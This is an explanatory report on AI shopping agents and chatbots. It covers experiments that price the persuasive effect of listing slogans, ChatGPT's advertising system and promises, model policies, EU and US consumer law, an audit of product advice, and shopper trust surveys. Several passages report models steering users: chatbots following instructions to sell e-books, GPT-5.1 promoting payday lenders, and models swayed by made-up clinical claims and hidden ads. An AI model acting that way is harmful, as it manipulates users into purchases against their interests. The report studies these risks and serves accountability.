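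Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence in a product listing is worth to a seller. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. The extra price at that point is the value of the sentence. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products, and the table shows some results for headphones.

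| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

Measuring a claim's effect in terms of price shows differences that don't appear in choice rates. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose the product with the best-seller claim, but it also nearly always chose a product with an extra neutral sentence. The best-seller claim was worth about 13% of the price, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while the neutral sentence was worth about 2%.

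An endorsement or a sales figure may be useful information if it is true, so an agent that pays more because of it isn't necessarily making a mistake. But both sentences in the first row state the same return rate, and GPT-4o would still accept a price 22% higher for the positive version. The positive wording persuades the model without making its judgment more accurate, and the user pays the higher price.

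A low figure in the table can mean that the sentence has little effect on a model or that the model gives price a lot of weight. The second explanation partly applies to Claude Sonnet, which favored the product with the expert endorsement at equal prices but stopped choosing it once it cost slightly more. At the other extreme, Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price. With two identical products, it picked the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials, which is a bigger problem for users who delegate their shopping to such a model than the influence of sellers' slogans.

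False claims can also sway a model's recommendation. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, had three models choose among ten skincare products, one from a known brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and description, the models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials. A rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough for an unknown brand to beat it half the time. Authoritative-sounding language, including made-up clinical evidence, let the unknown brand win 73% of the time with no change in the product. With scarcity claims and other open sales pressure, it won only about 10–13% of the time.

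The advantage mostly disappears when every brand makes such claims. When one invented brand used them, the known brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%, but when all nine did, it recovered to 93.8%. Brands that didn't make the claims when others did received no recommendations, so each seller has a reason to exaggerate even though the exaggerations largely cancel out. The credibility record that Zheng and colleagues propose might help, and an agent could also check whether a clinical trial cited in a listing exists.

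The labels a platform puts on products can also affect what an AI agent chooses. In one set of tests in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of selection by almost nine, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered them by about a fifth. When the agent was told to ignore position and put price first, the badge multiplied the odds by only 1.3. As with the flights, the agent was less easily swayed when the user gave clear criteria.

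A product's position on the page also matters, though perhaps less than it does for people. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. Compared with people, the models searched more, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product by a smaller amount. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning, so a user's exposure to this bias depends partly on a reasoning setting she may never see.

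An agent can discount a sponsored product only if it can tell which products are sponsored. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for advertisements in the outside tools that agents call to search or compare products. They found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of the 101,363 open servers they examined. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, only 9.3% had an explicit label. Users see even a labelled advertisement only through the model's answer, which may omit the label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag for each paid item, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model wrote.

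A user with a buying agent relies on a whole process rather than on one suggestion at a time. That process includes which shops the agent searches, which claims it treats as true and how much extra it will pay because of them. Appropriate reliance then means delegating the purchases the agent handles well and checking the others. For example, the user might let it reorder batteries under a price limit but ask to see three options before it buys headphones.

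Researchers could let an agent buy products for people, then show them the products it passed over, without the sellers' slogans. The share of people who would have preferred one of those products at its listed price would give a first estimate of how often delegation led to a purchase they should have refused.

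## Deployed shopping assistants: promises, legal duties and outside checks

The e-book and flight experiments tested what a chatbot does when a company tells it to sell. By contrast, OpenAI, which runs the most widely used chatbot, ChatGPT, promises to keep the advertising it sells beside the chatbot's answers out of the answers. Outsiders can check only part of that promise.

### Advertising and buying agents in late 2026

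OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion in August, or roughly a dollar a year per weekly user.

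ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers, and only to adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced an advertising format with product pictures, which can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Emma Lurie and three other researchers used 91 simulated accounts to study the early advertisements. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see them.

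Other companies place advertisements differently. Qiu and Mei, citing Google's official pages in May 2026, report that Google shows them above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries. Microsoft separates them from the answers of its assistant, Copilot. Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, also carries advertisements, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Anthropic does not sell advertising in its assistant, Claude, according to *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026).

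ChatGPT's advertising system runs separately from the one that writes replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how it works. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries to find advertisements that might match. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and suggests advertisements. Advertisers then compete in an auction and pay per thousand views or per click. Qiu and Mei describe it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance.

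In an invented example of such an auction, one kettle maker bids $2 per click and has a relevance score of 0.5, while another bids $1.50 and has a score of 0.9. If the auction multiplies each bid by its relevance score, the second maker wins by 1.35 to 1.00. It pays about $1.11 per click, just enough to match the first maker's total. The weighting spares users some irrelevant advertisements, but a product can be relevant to a conversation without being suitable, as a leaky kettle would be in a conversation about kettles.

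Chatbots have also started to complete purchases. In October 2025 Walmart announced that shoppers would be able to buy its products inside ChatGPT by pressing a button, at first one item at a time (Fortune, 2025). Newer personal agents need less supervision. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

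Keeping advertisements separate from an assistant's answers protects users less when the assistant is an agent that buys things. OpenAI can keep its own advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers, but an agent also reads shops' pages and search results that carry other companies' advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues found advertisements in agents' tools, and few of them were labelled.

### What OpenAI promises

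OpenAI's central promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company also promises to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user, label every advertisement as sponsored and set it apart visually. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. Users can dismiss an advertisement, find out why they saw it and turn off personalisation. On the Free plan, they can also opt out of advertising in exchange for fewer messages a day.

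If OpenAI keeps this promise, it will not use the most effective technique in the e-book experiment, which was to slant the chatbot's own descriptions of the books.

The promise doesn't cover the quality of the advertised product, and it leaves OpenAI with some commercial interest in the answers. Even if no advertiser influences a reply, a service that sells advertising gains when people bring it their shopping questions and stay longer. Training ChatGPT to keep people talking would break the promise, as OpenAI words it, only if the training made answers less helpful, which is hard to establish from outside.

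Other parts of the policy have already changed. In February, OpenAI kept advertisements away from conversations on sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the company accepted some health and finance advertising and had changed its rules four times since March. In both fields, a bad purchase can harm the user much more than a good one helps her. OpenAI lists the independence of answers among the things that "will always remain true", which at least makes that promise harder to drop quietly.

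OpenAI reported in March that advertising had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, and that few people dismissed the advertisements. The trust result is reassuring for the business but is little evidence of whether the trust is deserved. The dismissal rate may be low because people find the advertisements useful or because they scroll past them.

Companies and users already judged the trustworthiness of recommenders differently before chatbots gave shopping advice. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who worked on recommenders and 20 who used them, on Chinese platforms that sell meals, travel and other local services. The practitioners had tried to protect privacy and earn trust, but users considered these efforts insufficient. The researchers attributed such disagreements partly to unequal power and partly to different goals and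 ways of evaluating the system. The sample was small and covered one type of platform, but the findings give a reason not to rely only on a company's own trust figures.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents matter for shops and other businesses that build assistants on the models, because OpenAI's promise about advertising covers only ChatGPT.

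Under the versions of the Model Spec that OpenAI published in late 2025, the assistant may not steer users to pursue its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts. It also may not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. The revenue rule doesn't settle how the model should act for a shop, because a business can give it commercial instructions within limits set elsewhere in the document.

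Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses that case more directly. A business may restrict what Claude helps with, for example by having it discuss only the business's own products, but may not turn it against users by having it create false urgency or exploit their emotions against their interests. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It compares justified trust in an AI to trust in a good encyclopedia, and adds that such trust should depend on how reliable the source is. This condition is close to Lee and See's definition of appropriate trust.

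Neither document guarantees that models will behave as it describes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often promoted payday lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released shortly before the constitution, almost never did, but it followed instructions to sell e-books as readily as the other models. A rule against harming users' basic interests may stop a model from selling ruinous loans but still allow it to persuade people to buy books that don't suit them.

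### Which laws require disclosure and which restrict steering

American and European law contains both duties to tell people something and limits on how a company may influence them.

| Rule | Main duty | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Don't deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Both |
| US endorsement guides | Disclose a payment behind a recommendation | Disclosure |
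| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Disclose paid search results; don't mislead or unduly influence consumers | Both |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Label advertisements and name who paid; explain the main factors behind recommendations | Disclosure |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Don't design an interface that deceives or manipulates users | Steering |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Disclosure |
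| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Don't use manipulative or exploitative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Steering |

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and leaving out a fact can be enough. Under its endorsement guides, anyone who endorses a product should clearly disclose a payment that the audience wouldn't expect. By that reasoning, a shop whose chatbot secretly favoured sponsored books would probably be breaking the law.

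A label weakens the case against the shop, but the commission could still argue that the sales talk was misleading or unfair. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. Even so, a payday loan pressed on someone who can't pay the rent fits this test much better than a disappointing novel.

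The European directive on unfair practices bans companies from presenting paid search results without clearly disclosing the payment. It also bans misleading or aggressive practices that cause the average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. This second ban covers steering consumers in these ways, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the purchase seriously harmed the consumer.

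The AI Act's prohibitions are harder to breach. Article 5 prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It separately prohibits exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same condition about harm. The recitals, which guide interpretation, add that ordinary lawful advertising doesn't count as manipulation. Article 5 probably doesn't cover the e-book chatbot, and the older consumer directive seems better suited to that case. Article 5 might cover an assistant that targeted desperate people with ruinous loans.

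The AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. He points out that such a notice can't correct a wrong specification. It doesn't reveal a sponsor either.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Articles 25 to 27 of the act, on manipulative interfaces, advertising labels and recommender transparency, apply to "online platforms" such as marketplaces and social networks. The act treats search engines as a separate category, so those three articles don't clearly cover ChatGPT. Designation does mean that OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to consumers, pay for an independent audit every year, give approved researchers access to data and publish a searchable archive of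 its advertisements. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so these duties should take effect around the end of December 2026.

The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to cover manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

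Disclosure duties are easier to enforce than limits on steering, because a regulator can check the screen for a label. To enforce a limit on steering, the regulator usually has to show what the customer would have done otherwise, and sometimes that the customer was harmed. But labels hardly reduced how often people chose sponsored products in the e-book experiment, so disclosure duties may also protect shoppers least.

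### An audit of product advice

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, September 2026) is an audit of the advice that consumers get from ChatGPT and from Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews. The audit used 117 real questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations, all asking for a physical product in general terms. Half of the questions had eight words or fewer.

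The researchers put each question to each service three times, usually about two hours apart. They used Dutch internet addresses and stayed logged out so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. They also sent the questions to the two companies' APIs, which software developers use to access the models. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. Google's search page gave a usable AI Overview in only 134 of 351 attempts. The researchers checked a language model's judgements against their own on a sample, then used the model to classify the answers.

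The first three rows of the table cover the 700 answers on the consumer services that recommended a product or brand. The last two rows show how much the answers to the same question had in common.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
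| Overlap in products between repeats | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Overlap in source websites between repeats | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The overlap is the number of products that two answers share, divided by the number of different products across both. Two lists of five with two products in common have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. Two lists of five would share one or two products at ChatGPT's figure of 0.18, and about three at AI Overviews' figure. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

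ChatGPT thus gave the most personal and definite advice, but its recommendations changed the most when someone asked again. A shopper who reads "my pick" may think the judgement is settled, although asking again two hours later would probably have produced mostly different products. The advice may still be good, since a dozen phones may suit the same person equally well, but the confident wording is a poor guide to how much better one product is than the others. The researchers didn't measure how shoppers reacted to the wording or how good the products were, so the audit can't show whether the wording causes overreliance.

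The services also relied on different sources. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average 5.4% of the websites they displayed, and about three-quarters of comparisons had none in common. Review and other editorial sites made up 57% of the websites in ChatGPT's answers but 25% in AI Overviews, which drew more on forums, shops and manufacturers. The researchers regard this breakdown as exploratory because they only spot-checked the model that sorted the websites by type.

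ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of their source websites when given the same question less than a second apart, and Gemini's shared 15%. Most earlier studies of language models as shopping advisers used APIs and questions written by researchers, so their results don't necessarily describe what a customer sees, though they may still describe the underlying models well.

### Why an audit seldom finds the motive

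If an audit found that a chatbot recommended one phone maker far more often than independent reviewers did, the chatbot's answers alone might not reveal which of several possible causes was responsible. The maker might be an advertiser, might have tailored its web pages to language models, or might appear more often in the training data. The search tool might favour sites that happen to rate its phones highly. Licensing could also play a part, since OpenAI and Google both pay for access to Reddit's discussions, and OpenAI has a deal with the publisher Axel Springer.

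Users are not good at telling paid placements from ordinary answers either. The Schneier on Security essay mentions widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that they were seeing paid placements in its answers. The speculation began before OpenAI started testing advertisements there.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't test whether ChatGPT favoured its advertisers. Their logged-out sessions would have been poorly suited to this, because OpenAI had announced its advertising test for logged-in users. Through the API, they could see that ChatGPT's search returned 37 pages per question on average and that the answer cited about three, but they couldn't see why it cited those pages.

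A better test would compare how often a chatbot recommends a company's products before and after the company starts to advertise, with similar companies that don't advertise as a control. It would need many more answers than this audit collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in how often a product appears, an auditor would need about 1,100 answers from each period. Timing would also be a problem, because companies often advertise new products at launch, when a chatbot may recommend them simply because reviewers have just praised them.

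OpenAI could avoid that problem by switching advertising on for randomly chosen accounts and comparing their answers with those given to other accounts. The comparison would still miss any influence that affects every account equally, such as a change in training. Detecting that kind of influence would require access to the company's instructions, training goals and internal messages. The audits and data access under the Digital Services Act may provide some of this, and outsiders could at least learn the advertisers' names from the archive of advertisements.

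### What shoppers report

Most surveys of AI shopping come from companies that sell to retailers or brands, and their results differ widely. Product.ai, a commerce data company, found that 43% of American online shoppers had used an AI assistant to research a product in the previous 90 days. Of those who did, 86% checked the recommendation elsewhere before buying, and 14% trusted it enough to buy, according to EMARKETER's *AI product recommendations still require trust-building across channels*. For purchases over $25, 42% would not trust AI advice without checking it.

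Rithum, which sells software for managing product listings, surveyed 1,046 online shoppers in the United States and Britain with Retail Dive's studio. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Rithum research* reports that 64% of those aged 18 to 27 had bought something on an AI's recommendation without verifying it. This conflicts with the 86% less than it seems to, because someone who usually checks but once bought a phone case on impulse belongs in both groups. The other Rithum figure is harder to reconcile, because 95% of shoppers said they don't check an AI's information against the brand's website, while Product.ai lists brand websites among the places where people do check.

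In other surveys, caution depended on the product and on past experience. The public relations agency Idea Grove found that 98% of consumers looked for further evidence when an AI recommended a brand they didn't know (Morine, *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?*). In a survey of 846 Americans by the research company Gartner, 54% of those who had used generative AI for a recent purchase had needed to verify everything it told them (CXM, *Consumers Welcome AI Into the Shopping Journey*).

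Checking an assistant's advice against a second source protects shoppers only if the two sources are independent. In the September audit, ChatGPT displayed TechRadar more often than any other website, so a shopper who checks ChatGPT's choice of laptop on TechRadar may be reading the article that the advice came from. Checking also works better for facts than for omissions, because a shopper can confirm a laptop's battery life without learning that a better laptop exists.

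The figures for trust are even further apart. YouGov found that 13% of Americans completely or mostly trust AI shopping assistants, compared with 15% for company advertising. PwC's *The AI-powered consumer* reports that 97% of current users trusted AI recommendations in a May 2026 survey. However, PwC surveyed only people who already used AI and counted those who trusted its recommendations "somewhat", whereas YouGov's figure covers people who have never used an AI shopping assistant and excludes weaker trust. EMARKETER's *Shoppers ask AI for help but don't trust its advice* reports that 23% of 1,000 American shoppers surveyed by Profitero, an e-commerce analytics company, named AI assistants as a trusted source. None of these questions separates sponsored suggestions from ordinary ones, although shoppers may have good reason to trust the two differently.

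Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 Americans and found that no more than 11% were willing to let an AI decide what to buy, even for household supplies. The consultancy Accenture reports that 74% of more than 25,000 active AI users would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, according to WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*. Again, the surveys differ in both their samples and their questions, and a person can trust an agent more than a best friend to make a purchase without wanting either to make it.

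### How shoppers react to wrong advice

Few of these surveys asked whether the advice turned out to be good. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that one, by SmartCustomer, found that some shoppers regretted following an AI's suggestion. But shoppers who didn't notice that a suggestion was bad would have had no reason to regret it.

In an academic study from August 2026, Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues examined what happens when people do notice. They first interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who had encountered AI errors while shopping. They then gave 590 people from the same countries a short story in which an assistant's product advice was either accurate or made up. According to Nordqvist's summary, participants who read about made-up advice felt much more strongly that the service had failed them, with an average score of 4.48,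 compared with 2.18 for those who read about accurate advice.

People who felt let down became more sceptical and trusted the assistant less, and those whose trust fell most were the least inclined to keep using it or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for this loss of trust, the wrong advice had no significant direct effect on people's intentions to do either. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a notice about how the system worked, but it didn't significantly reduce their disappointment. In the interviews, people wanted companies to prevent further errors more than they wanted an apology.

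This supports the idea that reputation can discipline an adviser, at least for errors as obvious as those in the stories seem to have been. But nobody in the study bought anything, and the link between trust and later intentions is only a correlation, since the researchers randomly assigned the advice but not the loss of trust.

Shoppers may also blame somebody other than the adviser. Rithum reports that 58% of shoppers in its survey lost trust in the brand when a language model gave them wrong information. If a chatbot invents a product feature and the customer blames the manufacturer, the chatbot's owner loses less from the mistake and has less reason to prevent it.

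### Why a high rejection rate doesn't show good judgement

Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research reported in November in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). This rate doesn't show whether people are wary enough to look after themselves, because it would be the same whether they rejected the right products or the wrong ones. In this invented example, three shoppers each see 100 suggestions, of which 50 would suit them, and each rejects 60.

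| Shopper | Suitable items rejected (of 50) | Unsuitable items rejected (of 50) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Rejects at random | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Falls for the wrong sales pitches | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The third shopper is as selective as the first, but everything she accepts is unsuitable. This could happen if she distrusts plain descriptions and believes enthusiastic ones, and the shop writes enthusiastically about its worst products.

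A rejection may not even express distrust. A shopper who needs one kettle and is shown five will turn down at least four, even if all five would have served her well. People also turn down products because they can't afford them or already own one. Leaving the assistant is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction. HomePage News' *Survey* (2026) reports that 69% of early users in a survey commissioned by Nosto, which sells AI shopping tools, had immediately abandoned an assistant that showed them irrelevant products. But shoppers can spot an irrelevant product more easily than a relevant one that costs too much or will break within a year.

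A shop could test whether customers can spot poor suggestions by adding a few random products from the right category and describing them in the same style. If customers rejected 90% of the random products and 50% of the ones matched to them, they would be telling the two apart, at least to the extent that the shop's matching works. The shop could then test a new style of description. If it raised acceptance of both groups equally, the new style would be more persuasive but no more informative.
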